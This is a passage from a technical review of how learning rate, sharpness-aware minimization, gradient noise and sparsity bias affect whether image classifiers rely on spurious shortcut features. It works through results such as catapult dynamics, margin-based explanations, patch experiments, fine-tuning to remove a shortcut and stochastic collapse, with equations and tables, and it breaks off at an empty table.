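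Their theory covers a two-layer linear network in which the opposing feature favours both sides equally. They prove that sharpness first falls and then rises. Beyond a certain η, the feature starts to oscillate and grow again in this model, but they don't prove that it later fades. They add that the model leaves out partly useful features, such as a shortcut with a low conflict rate. They also note that methods that reduce oscillation sometimes improve performance on new data, which suggests that oscillation isn't always beneficial.

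### Catapults

Barsbey and colleagues liken their resets to the catapult mechanism described by Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. That paper divides learning rates into three ranges, based on the curvature λ₀ at the start of training. Below 2/λ₀, the curvature hardly changes early in training. Somewhat above 2/λ₀, the loss first rises sharply, the curvature drops, and training then settles in a flatter region. Above a maximum that depends on the network, training diverges. For ReLU networks, that maximum was about 12/λ₀ in the paper's experiments.

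The simplest version has n hidden units, no nonlinearity and one training example, whose target output is 0. With output f and curvature λ, each gradient step under squared loss gives exactly

$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{n}\Big)f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4)$$

Suppose η = 1, n = 1,000, λ = 3 and f = 1. The first factor is close to −2, so the output flips sign and doubles in size at each step. While f is small, the term f²/n is negligible and the curvature barely changes. By the fifth step the output is about −26 and the curvature is 2.7. Two steps later the output is about −3 and the curvature is 0.3, and after that the output shrinks smoothly to zero. The loss rises from 0.5 to more than 300 before it falls. With η below 2/3, the output shrinks from the start.

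In their experiments on full-size networks, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps. The best accuracy on ordinary test data often came from learning rates in the catapult range. But when they kept η times the number of steps the same across learning rates, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did about equally well at all learning rates up to the maximum, and lower curvature wasn't associated with better accuracy.

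Catapults may contribute to the results of the sweeps, but the catapult theory is not about shortcuts. It explains why training leaves steep regions, whichever features make them steep. It can explain reduced reliance on colour only if the steepest direction is the one in which the network uses colour, which opposing signals give a reason to expect. The catapult also happens early in training, but Barsbey and colleagues describe resets that recur. They trained their networks with cross-entropy, whereas Lewkowycz and colleagues used squared loss and left softmax classification for later work.

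Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first is to train at p = 0, which removes the examples that contradict the shortcut. Confident mistakes and opposing signals both need those examples, but a catapult needs only high curvature, so any benefit at p = 0 would point to something like a catapult. The second is full-batch training. Catapults and the oscillation of opposing signals both occur there, so both explanations predict that large steps help even without gradient noise. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* found no comparable gain under full-batch descent, which is evidence against both as the main cause, at least at the moderately large learning rates it considers.

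### The margin explanation

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why a network continues to use the shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the network could reach zero loss with that feature alone. Their explanation relies on the margin of an example, which is the amount by which the network's output favours the correct label. The margin is negative when the network makes a mistake.

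The example is a linear classifier. Each input contains the label itself (the core feature), a shortcut multiplied by B = 10, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier made no training errors and its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate on the rest.

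When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the max-margin solution, the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is scaled up by B, a small weight on it gives the aligned examples a large margin. The conflicting examples then need margin from another source, which can be the noise. In d dimensions, a weight vector on the noise coordinates proportional to the sum of label times noise over the conflicting examples raises each of their margins by an amount proportional to d and changes the other examples' margins by only about √d. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough conflicting examples and large enough B and d, the shortcut contributes more to the classifier's output than the core feature. This can happen even with more training examples than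 weights.

The conflicting examples end up memorized, as in Kumar's account, but this doesn't require early competition between features, because the preferred final solution itself relies on the shortcut. By contrast, in the same linear task with more examples than dimensions, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use only the core feature. Puli and colleagues designed loss functions that penalize margins above a threshold, and these raised worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets. On Waterbirds, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two seeds.

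Large learning rates are a cruder way to get the same result. On CelebA, with the usual hair-colour label, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training varied by more than 20 points between combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. The best network was trained with large values of both for 13 passes through the data, and its loss was about 0.4 on both aligned and conflicting examples. Puli and colleagues suggest that the large values make training unstable and stop margins from growing, which keeps them similar across examples. Barsbey and colleagues propose almost the reverse, that a large learning rate helps because logits grow fast.

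Barsbey and colleagues replied by measuring the ratio of the average loss on aligned examples to the average loss on conflicting ones, which would be 1 if the losses were equal. On Colored MNIST the ratio was 0.0039 at a low learning rate and 0.0034 at a high one. On Double MNIST it was 0.0095 at a low rate and 0.0000074 at a high one. The losses were less equal in the high-rate networks, which were more accurate. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the margin explanation doesn't generalize across datasets.

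The reply is evidence against uniform margins as a general explanation, but weaker evidence than it first appears. For correctly classified examples, the loss is roughly e to the power of minus the margin, so a ratio of losses corresponds to a difference in margins. On Double MNIST, that difference is about 4.7 at the low learning rate and 11.8 at the high rate. Barsbey and colleagues say that a high rate produces larger logits. If the high-rate network's logits are simply 2.5 times as large, its margins are no more uneven in relative terms than the low-rate network's. The training also differed. Puli and colleagues used weight decay and stopped early, while Barsbey and colleagues used no weight decay and continued to 100% training accuracy. A large η could limit margins in the first case and increase them in the second.

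Puli and colleagues also raise a problem for any explanation based on reweighting. For a linear classifier that separates the training data, giving some examples more weight doesn't change the max-margin solution that training eventually approaches. If a large η only reweighted conflicting examples, it wouldn't change how much that solution relies on the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues can answer that deep networks learn their features early, and that temporary reweighting can affect which features they learn. Their explanation then depends on what happens before the network has fitted all the training data.

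The CelebA results also show how much the benefit can depend on the tuning method. Ordinary training reached 72.8% when Puli and colleagues chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point by validation worst-group accuracy, but 57.5% when they chose them by average accuracy over the two hair-colour classes, without using gender information. The standard deviations are large (9.4 and 5.8 points over two seeds), but someone who doesn't know the shortcut may well pick a learning rate that leaves it in place.

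## Changing the learning rate or the optimizer partway through training

Barsbey and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in most of their runs, so their sweeps can't show when during training η has to be large. Experiments that change η partway through training can test this, and they can also help to distinguish avoidance from unlearning, since raising η late should help only if a large η causes unlearning.

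### A patch that the network learns late

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) wanted to explain why a network that starts with a small η at first does better than one that starts with a large η, even on validation data, but falls behind once the other network switches to a smaller η. In their CIFAR-10 example, this happened at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They suspected that the two networks learn different kinds of patterns first.

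To test this, they added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to the centre of CIFAR-10 images. Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 (20%) never had the patch. Each time the network was trained on one of the other 40,000, the input was the patch alone with probability 0.2 and the patch combined with the photograph with probability 0.8, so about 16% of all training examples were patches alone and 64% had both.

The patch was one random pattern shared by all classes, plus or minus a small deviation specific to each class. On the combined images, the deviation was at most 0.1 per pixel value, while the shared pattern had a typical size of 1.25. The two signs cancel out for a linear classifier, but a network can memorize the 20 resulting patterns. The patch never indicated a wrong class, so the conflict rate was zero. The network still needed the photographs to classify the 20% of examples without a patch.

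Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet16 for 60 epochs in three ways:

| Training | Validation accuracy with patches (%) | Validation accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, then 0.004 from epoch 30 | 95.35 | 87.61 |
| η = 0.004 throughout | 92.83 | 69.89 |
| η = 0.004, with noise added inside the network until epoch 30 | 94.43 | 81.36 |

The network trained with a learning rate of 0.004 throughout very quickly learned to classify images containing only the patch. The one that started at 0.1 learned to do this only after the learning rate dropped.

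Part of the 17.7-point difference on clean images is unrelated to the patch, because a large initial η also helps on ordinary CIFAR-10. When trained on the full set of clean images, the network with the large initial η reached about 90% and the small-η network about 83%. The patch therefore lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the first network and by 13 points for the second. When Li and colleagues trained the small-η network on only the 10,000 clean images, it reached 65%, not far below the 69.89% it reached after training on the patched data, so it had apparently learned little about photographs from the images that also carried the patch.

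The large initial η only delayed learning of the patch. The network still ended up using it, as shown by its score, which was almost 8 points higher on patched validation data than on clean images. No network dropped a feature that it had learned. The delay protected the core feature because the network could already recognize the photographs by the time it began to learn the patch.

The experiment doesn't measure reliance directly, because the clean images have no patch. A direct test needs photographs that carry the patch of another class, since a network can do well without the shortcut and still follow it when it indicates the wrong class. Li and colleagues also had to tune the patch, because at the wrong scale both networks would ignore it or both would overfit to it. Their result shows that a large initial η can delay a shortcut, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

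### The order-of-learning argument

Li and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. Each training input has two halves of d numbers, and the first half holds the core feature. A single linear boundary separates the two classes in this half, but the data are noisy, and finding the boundary's direction in d dimensions takes many examples.

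The second half corresponds to the patch. It points in one of three nearly identical directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ. The label is positive for the middle direction and negative for the outer two. No linear classifier can separate the middle direction from the outer two, but a network can memorize the three directions from few examples, using two well-placed hidden units. Some examples have an empty first half, some have an empty second half, and the rest have both halves filled.

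With a small η, the network memorizes the three directions quickly. The examples that contain both features then have a low loss and nearly stop affecting the weights. Once the patch gives such an example a margin of 4, the gradient of its loss with respect to the output has magnitude 0.018, down from 0.5 at the start. From then on, the network learns the core feature almost entirely from examples without the patch. The theorem assumes there are only about d/2 of these, which is too few to find the cut, so the network misclassifies a constant fraction of test examples without a patch.

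With a large η, noise prevents the network from memorizing the patch early on. The proof adds Gaussian noise to every gradient as a simplified form of batch noise. When η is large, this noise keeps changing which hidden units are active for a given input, and telling z from z ± ζ requires a precise arrangement of active units. If g is the part of the output that comes from the second half of the input, then before η drops

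$$\big|\,g(z+\zeta)+g(z-\zeta)-2g(z)\,\big| \;\lesssim\; d^{-1/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A network that gave the outer directions −1 and the middle one +1 would have a value of 4 here, so a value near zero means that it hasn't learned the pattern. The linear cut survives the noise, and the network learns it from every example that contains the core feature, with or without the patch.

In the theorem, η drops when the training loss falls to about q log 2, where q is the share of examples that contain only the patch. A network that guesses on those examples and fits all the others has this loss. After the drop, the set of active units barely changes, so the network can memorize the three directions without losing the cut. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, its final error is √(d/N) times that of the small-η network, where N is the number of training examples, or a tenth as large with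 100 examples per dimension.

In this proof, a large learning rate helps only because of the noise. Li and colleagues proved that a small learning rate gives the same guarantee if noise is added before each ReLU and later removed. In the patch experiment, adding this noise recovered about two-thirds of the difference on clean images. On ordinary CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65% in a single trial, compared with 90.41% for a large initial learning rate.

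It's doubtful that the argument applies to simpler shortcuts. A large η delays the patch because the patch is the harder of the two features to fit, even though a network can memorize it from few examples. Colour in Colored MNIST is probably easier than shape both to fit and to learn from few examples, since a linear classifier can read most of it. By the logic of the proof, a large η would let the network learn colour first and delay shape. The attributions of Barsbey and colleagues did show an early focus on colour, even at the large η. If a large η reduces reliance on colour, it probably does so other than by delaying it. Conversely, confident mistakes on conflicting examples can't explain the patch result, because the patched data contained no such examples.

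### How early a large learning rate has its effect

Barsbey and colleagues repeated their ResNet18 sweep on Colored MNIST but divided the learning rate by ten after step 1,000, which is less than two passes through the 60,000 images with batches of 100. They describe the results as qualitatively identical to those with a constant learning rate, so networks with a larger initial rate still ended with higher balanced accuracy. Lowering the rate evidently doesn't make these networks rely heavily on the shortcut again.

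This doesn't prove that the first 1,000 steps produce the benefit, because the later steps could have contributed too. Every run had its η divided by the same factor, so a run that started at 0.1 continued at 0.01, still ten times the starting value of a run at 0.001.

A second experiment avoids this problem by giving all its runs the same final learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with a starting learning rate of 0.1, lowered it to 0.001 by step S, and varied S. They compared the final accuracy with that of networks trained at a constant 0.1 and a constant 0.001. When S was 1,000, or two passes through the data, the large learning rate had already had almost its full effect. The data were ordinary CIFAR-10 images without a planted shortcut, so the experiment measured only test accuracy. The result applies to shortcuts only if Barsbey and colleagues are right that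 large learning rates help on CIFAR-10 by reducing reliance on hidden shortcuts.

Measured as learning rate times number of steps, a thousand steps at η = 0.1 is as much training as 100,000 steps (200 passes through the data) at η = 0.001. The effect may be complete by then simply because the network has done most of its learning.

An effect within the first two epochs could still mean that the network unlearned the colour shortcut rather than avoided it, because its reliance on colour could rise for a few hundred steps and fall again before step 1,000. To tell these apart would require measurements every few steps during this period.

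In the Colored MNIST setting, Barsbey and colleagues continued training beyond 100% training accuracy until the loss fell below 0.00001. Balanced accuracy hardly changed at either low or high learning rates. A network trained with a small learning rate therefore doesn't catch up with one trained with a large learning rate if it trains for longer, at least down to that loss. Any unlearning of the shortcut is mostly over once the network classifies all its training images correctly, which makes sense if it has memorized the conflicting images and has no mistakes left to correct.

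Slower changes could still appear with further training. Training here stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁵, but Puli and colleagues trained their linear classifier to a loss about ten thousand times lower. Flat accuracy at 10⁻⁵ is therefore weak evidence about the final solution that their theory describes.

The benefit also persists under a more typical schedule. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet50 on Colored MNIST with another optimizer, PSGD, and a schedule that raises the learning rate, holds it steady and then lowers it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% across learning rates.

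### Switching to SAM at the end

With SAM, the last epochs seem to matter most, at least for ordinary test accuracy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to SAM (radius ρ = 0.05) at different points. All runs used the same initial weights, batch order and other settings, so they were identical up to the switch.

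For a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error and test loss as using it throughout training. Sharpness, measured as the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, fell about as far. Results were similar for other networks and for CIFAR-100. Using SAM early in training made little difference to the final network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed a similar effect in 2022 but did not pursue it.

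In Zhou and colleagues' theory, SAM first leaves the minimum SGD found, then quickly settles in a flatter one within the same valley of the loss. Their simplest example is a network with two weights, u and v, and output tanh(v tanh(ux)). It has to output 0 for the single input x = 1. Any weights with v = 0 do this, and the sharpness there is tanh²(u). SGD can stop at u = 2, where the sharpness is 0.93. SAM then moves along the valley towards smaller u, and at u = 0.5 the sharpness is 0.21.

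In this example every minimum in the valley computes the same function, since the output is 0 for all inputs when v = 0. SAM makes the solution much flatter without changing any predictions, which shows that sharpness can fall without a change in the features a network uses. In real networks, however, SAM applied late in training does change predictions, since it lowers test error.

These experiments measured test error, test loss and sharpness on the standard CIFAR datasets. They didn't include a planted shortcut or measure reliance on one, so they don't show whether using SAM for the last few epochs reduces that reliance. The proof about how SAM affects feature learning covers only the early phase of training, which hardly mattered in these experiments. SAM may well have two separate effects, an early one on features and a late one on sharpness.

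Testing this would take little compute. One could train a network on Colored MNIST with SGD, switch to SAM for the last five epochs, and compare its balanced accuracy with that of networks trained only with SGD or only with SAM.

### Networks that already rely on a shortcut

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, come closest to testing whether a larger η can remove an established shortcut. They added a 3 × 3-pixel box, whose position indicated the class, to some CIFAR-10 images. The remaining images had no box, so the box never contradicted the class. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs using SGD with momentum, starting at η = 0.1 and dividing it by 10 at epochs 40 and 80.

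The networks came to rely on the box even though training started with a large η. This fits the suspicion that large steps don't delay learning a simple shortcut the way they delayed learning the patch. But Lubana and colleagues didn't compare these networks with networks trained from scratch at a small η, which might have relied on the box even more.

They then fine-tuned the networks for another 100 epochs on images without boxes, using different initial learning rates. With a large η, the networks stopped relying on the box, and moving it no longer hurt their predictions. With a small or medium η, the networks responded to the box much as before. However, a network trained with a box in every image changed even with a small η. Lubana and colleagues explain that this network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to learn new features to classify images without boxes.

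Lubana and colleagues also followed the straight line in weight space from each original network to its fine-tuned version. With a small or medium η, accuracy on images with boxes stayed high all along the line. With a large η it dropped partway, so a barrier of high loss separated the two networks. They conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if such a barrier remains even after their units are reordered to match, and they prove this for a simplified one-layer case. If late SAM stays within one valley, that is only weak evidence against it removing shortcuts, because two networks without a barrier between them can also use different features.

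In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues held back 2,500 images without boxes, trained ResNet-18 networks on the other 47,500, and fine-tuned them on the 2,500. They tested each network on images without a box, images with a randomly placed box, and boxes combined with a random photograph. The last column below shows how often the network chose the class indicated by the box in the third test (chance is about 10%). The figures are averages over three seeds.

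| Training images with a box | η in fine-tuning | Accuracy, no box (%) | Accuracy, random box (%) | Follows the box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 75.8 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| 70% | 0.001 | 74.9 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 71.3 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 69.9 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7 | 15.3 | 90.7 |

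The first row confirms that accuracy without the shortcut is a poor measure of reliance. The network classified 75.7% of images correctly with no box but only 23.6% with a random box. The same could be true of the networks that Li and colleagues tested on clean images.

In every pair of rows, the network relied less on the box after fine-tuning at the larger η. The difference was small when 60% of the training images had boxes and large when 90% did. Perhaps the networks that had seen more boxes had learned less about the objects and had to change more during fine-tuning, which would be a milder form of the exception above. The benefit was less consistent on other data. On CIFAR-100 images with coloured boxes, accuracy with a random box never exceeded 13% at either η. On CIFAR-10 photographs joined to small pictures of clothing, the corresponding accuracy was between 40% and 44% at the larger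 η and between 31% and 38% at the smaller one.

Lubana and colleagues also tried a large η on the 2,500 images. It made the networks mostly insensitive to the box, but accuracy on images without a box was often poor, and they left those results out of their table. They compare this to training from scratch on the same 2,500 images, which reached only 47.5%. The large steps probably made the network unlearn much of what it knew about the objects along with the box.

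Lubana and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that removes the shortcut more selectively. It forces a barrier between the old and new weights and pulls each class's average representations with and without the box closer together. For the networks trained with 60% boxes, it gave 74.1% accuracy on images without a box and 73.4% on images with a random one. But unlike changing η, the method needs the images with boxes as well as the 2,500 without, and it uses extra loss terms that target the shortcut explicitly.

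The fine-tuning results are limited evidence about the effect of η for two reasons. A larger η makes more training progress in the same number of epochs, so the networks with a small η may have changed too little in the 100-epoch experiment. More importantly, fine-tuning used images without boxes, unlike the original training data. On these images, relying on the box brings no benefit but also causes no mistakes, because units that respond only to the box are inactive. On the original data, using the box keeps lowering the loss, so training can push a network that briefly stops using the box to use it again.

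None of these four groups reports a test that holds the data fixed. Such a test would continue training a network that already relies on a shortcut, changing only η, the batch size or the use of SAM. A control run would keep the old settings for the same amount of training.

The outcome would probably depend on when the change is made. While the network still misclassifies conflicting examples, a larger η could act through its confident mistakes on them. Once the network has memorized those examples, a larger η would have to make the current weights unstable to have an effect. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the curvature limit 2/η from 2,000 to 20, so it would push a network whose curvature lies between those values away from its current weights. It is an open question whether the network would then learn to use shape or return to colour.

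## Gradient noise and the pull towards fewer features

In one line of theory, gradient noise drives weights to zero, merges neurons and leaves the network with fewer features. This helps against a shortcut only if the shortcut is one of the features that disappear. The proof by Li and colleagues, in which noise delays learning of the patch, might suggest nearly the opposite, that noise generally spreads learning over more features.

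### Noise that shrinks weights

Noise whose size doesn't depend on a weight's value adds a random amount with mean zero to the weight at every step. This makes the weight jitter but doesn't pull it towards zero. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that, with such noise and a quadratic loss, the weights averaged over runs exactly follow the path of noiseless gradient descent.

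Noise proportional to a weight, by contrast, tends to shrink it, even when the expected weight stays the same. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the expected weight never changes. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, and ten of each leave it at about 6% of its starting value. The average stays constant only because a few runs end with very large weights.

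In continuous time, let μ be the rate at which the gradient makes a small positive weight grow, s the strength of the noise, and dB a random increment with variance dt. The two kinds of noise are then

$$\text{fixed: } dw = \mu w\,dt + s\,dB, \qquad \text{proportional: } dw = \mu w\,dt + s\,w\,dB$$

and for proportional noise the logarithm of the weight follows

$$d\log w = \Big(\mu-\frac{s^2}{2}\Big)dt + s\,dB$$

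In a typical run, the weight therefore grows only if μ exceeds s²/2. Noise of a fixed size has no such threshold, because it keeps pushing the weight away from zero even when the weight is tiny.

Part of the gradient noise in a neural network scales with the weights. Consider a hidden neuron with input weight a and output weight b that adds bσ(ax) to the output, where σ(0) = 0. The gradient for a contains the factor b, and the gradient for b contains the factor σ(ax), which is small when a is small. If both weights are zero, the gradient is zero for every example, so no batch can move them. Near zero, the gradients and their differences across examples shrink roughly in proportion to the weights.

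### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study regions of weight space that SGD can't leave once it enters them. In one such region, a neuron's weights are all zero. In another, two neurons have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Chen and colleagues show that noise can pull a network into these regions even when this raises the training loss.

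For a single weight w with such a region at zero, the pull wins if

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0) > 0, \qquad D(w)=\frac{\eta}{2B}\,V(w)$$

where V(w) is the variance of the single-example gradients. The first term is negative if moving the weight away from zero would lower the loss. The second is the effect of noise, and doubling η or halving the batch size B doubles it. A neuron has to be useful enough to overcome the noise.

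The loss ¼(w² − μ)² has minima at w = ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. If the noise has size s times w, the weight collapses to zero once s² exceeds 2μ and stays there, even though the loss between the two minima is highest at zero.

For a neuron with one input x and target y, trained by squared loss with fresh noise of amplitude ζ added to the labels, the condition is

$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\big|\sum_i x_i y_i\big|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

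The right side is the signal strength. If the inputs and targets are all ±1, the signal strength is 1 for a core feature that equals the label and 1 − 2p for a shortcut with conflict rate p. At p = 0.1, the shortcut's signal strength is 0.8, so a noise level between 0.8 and 1 would remove a small neuron that responds to the shortcut but not one that responds to the core feature.

This only works if a single neuron can detect a signal from the core feature. In the XOR task of LaBonte and Muthukumar, neither of the two core inputs correlates with the label on its own, so the right side is zero for both. A neuron learning the core feature from these inputs would collapse under any noise, while the shortcut neuron could survive. Noise is more likely to remove the core neuron instead of the shortcut neuron when the core feature is harder to learn.

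Chen and colleagues also analyse a two-layer linear network that learns several independent patterns. When the strength the network gives a pattern is near zero, that strength typically grows at the rate 2s̃ − ηζ², where s̃ is the pattern's strength in the data and ζ is again the noise amplitude. The network never learns patterns with s̃ below ηζ²/2.

Suppose ηζ² = 0.6 and the data contain patterns of strength 0.5 and 0.2. The stronger pattern grows at a rate of 0.4 and the weaker one shrinks at a rate of 0.2. If η then drops tenfold, the weaker pattern starts growing at a rate of 0.34. But it starts from a tiny value, and each step is now a tenth as large for a given rate, so reversing the shrinkage from 100 steps at the large η takes about 590 steps at the small one. Chen and colleagues use this delay to explain why a long initial phase with a large η improves test accuracy. In their model,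 the weak patterns are mostly errors in the training targets. If a dataset's weak pattern is its core feature, the same delay would be harmful.

They measured collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 by counting the independent neurons in each layer, meaning those that had neither vanished nor become near-copies of others. Larger learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Staying longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping to 0.01 had the same effect, even after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, and also gave higher final accuracy.

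Changing the batch size had a much less regular effect on the number of independent neurons. This fits poorly with the theory, in which halving B should act like doubling η, and it is unclear how much of the collapse in these networks comes from noise. A lower neuron count also doesn't necessarily mean fewer features, since two identical neurons encode only one feature. The datasets had no planted shortcut, so the experiments can't show which features survived.

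### How large steps sustain the noise

Batch noise normally fades during training. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by rewriting SGD as full-batch gradient descent with altered labels. When SGD draws one of n examples, full-batch descent would take the same step if the error on that example were n times as large and the label of every other example equalled the network's current prediction. For squared loss, the variance of this label noise is proportional to the training loss, so it vanishes once the network fits the data.

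A large learning rate η can prevent this. The weights bounce between the two sides of a valley and the loss stays roughly constant, so the noise continues. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this noise makes the network's outputs on the training examples less sensitive to the weights, which switches off neurons that the network doesn't need.

They tested this by measuring the share of a layer's activations that were distinct and non-zero, treating highly correlated ones as the same. Near the output of a DenseNet-100, an image network, the share was typically 50–60% at small learning rates and 10–20% at larger ones. In the CIFAR-100 runs without momentum or data augmentation, test error was 60% at a small learning rate and 35% at a large one. They leave open whether the sparser features cause the lower error.

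All these DenseNet runs used batches of 256, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the noise from that of the step size. Andriushchenko and colleagues separated the two in a much simpler linear model. SGD with large steps found the sparse solution, but SGD with small steps didn't, and full-batch descent with large steps generally didn't either. In that model, large steps matter because they keep the noise from fading.

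### Which feature a sparse solution keeps

That model was a diagonal linear network, which makes linear predictions but computes each weight from two trained numbers as $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) analyzes which solution the network reaches when many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent with tiny steps, started at $u_i = v_i = \alpha$, approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if $\alpha$ is large, and the one with the smallest sum of the weights' absolute values if $\alpha$ is small. The second solution usually has many weights at exactly zero.

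Their theorem is that batch noise acts like a smaller start. A continuous-time model of SGD reaches the solution that noiseless descent would reach from

$$\alpha_i^{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,\exp(-2\eta\,h_i A), \qquad A=\int_0^\infty L\,dt$$

where $h_i$ is the mean square of input i and A is the training loss accumulated over the run. The longer the loss stays high, the closer the solution comes to the smallest sum of absolute weights.

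Pesme and colleagues checked this with 40 training examples, 100 inputs and a target that depended on only five of the inputs. At the same η, SGD's solution did better on new data than the full-batch solution. They then computed the effective start from the SGD run, and full-batch descent from that start reached nearly the same solution as SGD. Because η was equal throughout, the comparison isolates the effect of the noise, which few experiments on deep networks do. They point out that their result depends on the structure of batch noise and wouldn't hold for noise of equal size in every direction.

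The effect can be negligible if α is already small. In one experiment in *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), on a two-layer diagonal network with a small initialization, single-example batches and injected noise led to the same solution as full-batch descent, presumably because descent without noise was already near the smallest sum of absolute weights. In another experiment, full-batch training reached a low loss without recovering a sparse target, and both single-example batches and injected noise recovered it better. The injected noise was drawn independently of the weights, so noise doesn't always have to be proportional to the weights to produce a sparser result.

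A small example shows what sparsity does to a shortcut. Let the shortcut have strength 2 and the core feature strength 1, and let the output have to equal 1:

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The sum of squares is smallest at (0.4, 0.2), where the shortcut supplies 80% of the output. The sum of absolute values is smallest at (0.5, 0), where the shortcut supplies all of the output. Without conflicting examples, the pull towards sparsity removes the core feature because the shortcut is the stronger input and needs less weight.

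Now add one conflicting example, on which the shortcut contributes −2 and the target is still 1. The network can memorize this example through a private input of strength m that is zero on all other examples:

$$-2w_1 + w_2 + m\,w_3 = 1$$

The core feature alone, with weights (0, 1, 0), satisfies both equations, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 1. For the shortcut plus memorization, with weights (0.5, 0, 2/m), the sum is 0.5 + 2/m. The core feature therefore has the smaller sum when m is below 4, and the shortcut plus memorization has the smaller sum when m is above 4. The table gives the shortcut's share of the output on aligned examples.

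| Training data | Smallest sum of squares | Smallest sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting example | 80% | 100% |
| One conflicting example, m = 2 | 44% | 0% |
| One conflicting example, m = 4 | 67% | Tie, anything from 0% to 100% |
| One conflicting example, m = 8 | 76% | 100% |

Sparsity can therefore favour either feature. More conflicting examples favour the core feature, because the network must memorize each one separately. With k conflicting examples, the favoured feature switches at m = 4k.

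Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, simulated a task much like Puli and colleagues' linear one, with a shortcut of scale 4, a core feature of scale 1 and 1,200 noise inputs of scale 20. The training examples were easy to memorize, and the classifier again relied on the shortcut.

When memorization is spread over many inputs, as in both of these tasks, the sum of squares and the sum of absolute values can penalize it very differently. Suppose each of the 298 noise coordinates in the task of Puli and colleagues is +1 or −1 on the one conflicting example. Spreading the weight evenly over all of them adds as much to the sum of squares as using one private input with m = √298, or about 17, but as much to the sum of absolute values as using one with m = 1. If we ignore the effect of these weights on other examples, the solution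 with the smallest sum of squares takes 79% of its output from the shortcut and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values takes none, so a pull towards sparsity would remove the shortcut here. In a deep network, though, a few neurons may respond strongly to one particular image, and they would act more like a private input with a large m.

The theorem of Pesme and colleagues also has a less obvious consequence, because the factor $h_i$ makes the effective start shrink faster for stronger inputs. When α is small, the network approximately minimizes

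$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\Big(\log\frac1\alpha + 2\eta\,h_i A\Big)$$

In the case without a conflicting example, h is 4 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature. The penalty is ½ log(1/α) + 4ηA for using only the shortcut and log(1/α) + 2ηA for using only the core feature. The core feature has the lower penalty once 4ηA exceeds log(1/α), which for α = 0.01 happens when ηA is above about 1.15.

Batch noise can't cause this switch in the example, because the training examples are identical and so have identical gradients, but label noise might. Pesme and colleagues show that adding fresh random errors to the labels at every step acts like adding a constant to the loss inside A. Enough label noise could therefore make A large enough for the network to prefer the core feature even at p = 0, if training still converges. This assumes that the shortcut is easy to learn because its input values are large.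 The formula gives no reason to expect the same switch when a shortcut is easy because it needs only a simple decision boundary.

### Pretraining on wrong labels

In the best direct test of label noise, *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) flipped 10% of the training labels once, trained networks to fit the noisy labels, and then continued training on the correct ones. Their data included a four-coordinate version of the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, images that stack a handwritten digit (the shortcut) on a picture of clothing, and Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut.

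| Data | Test condition | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, after wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
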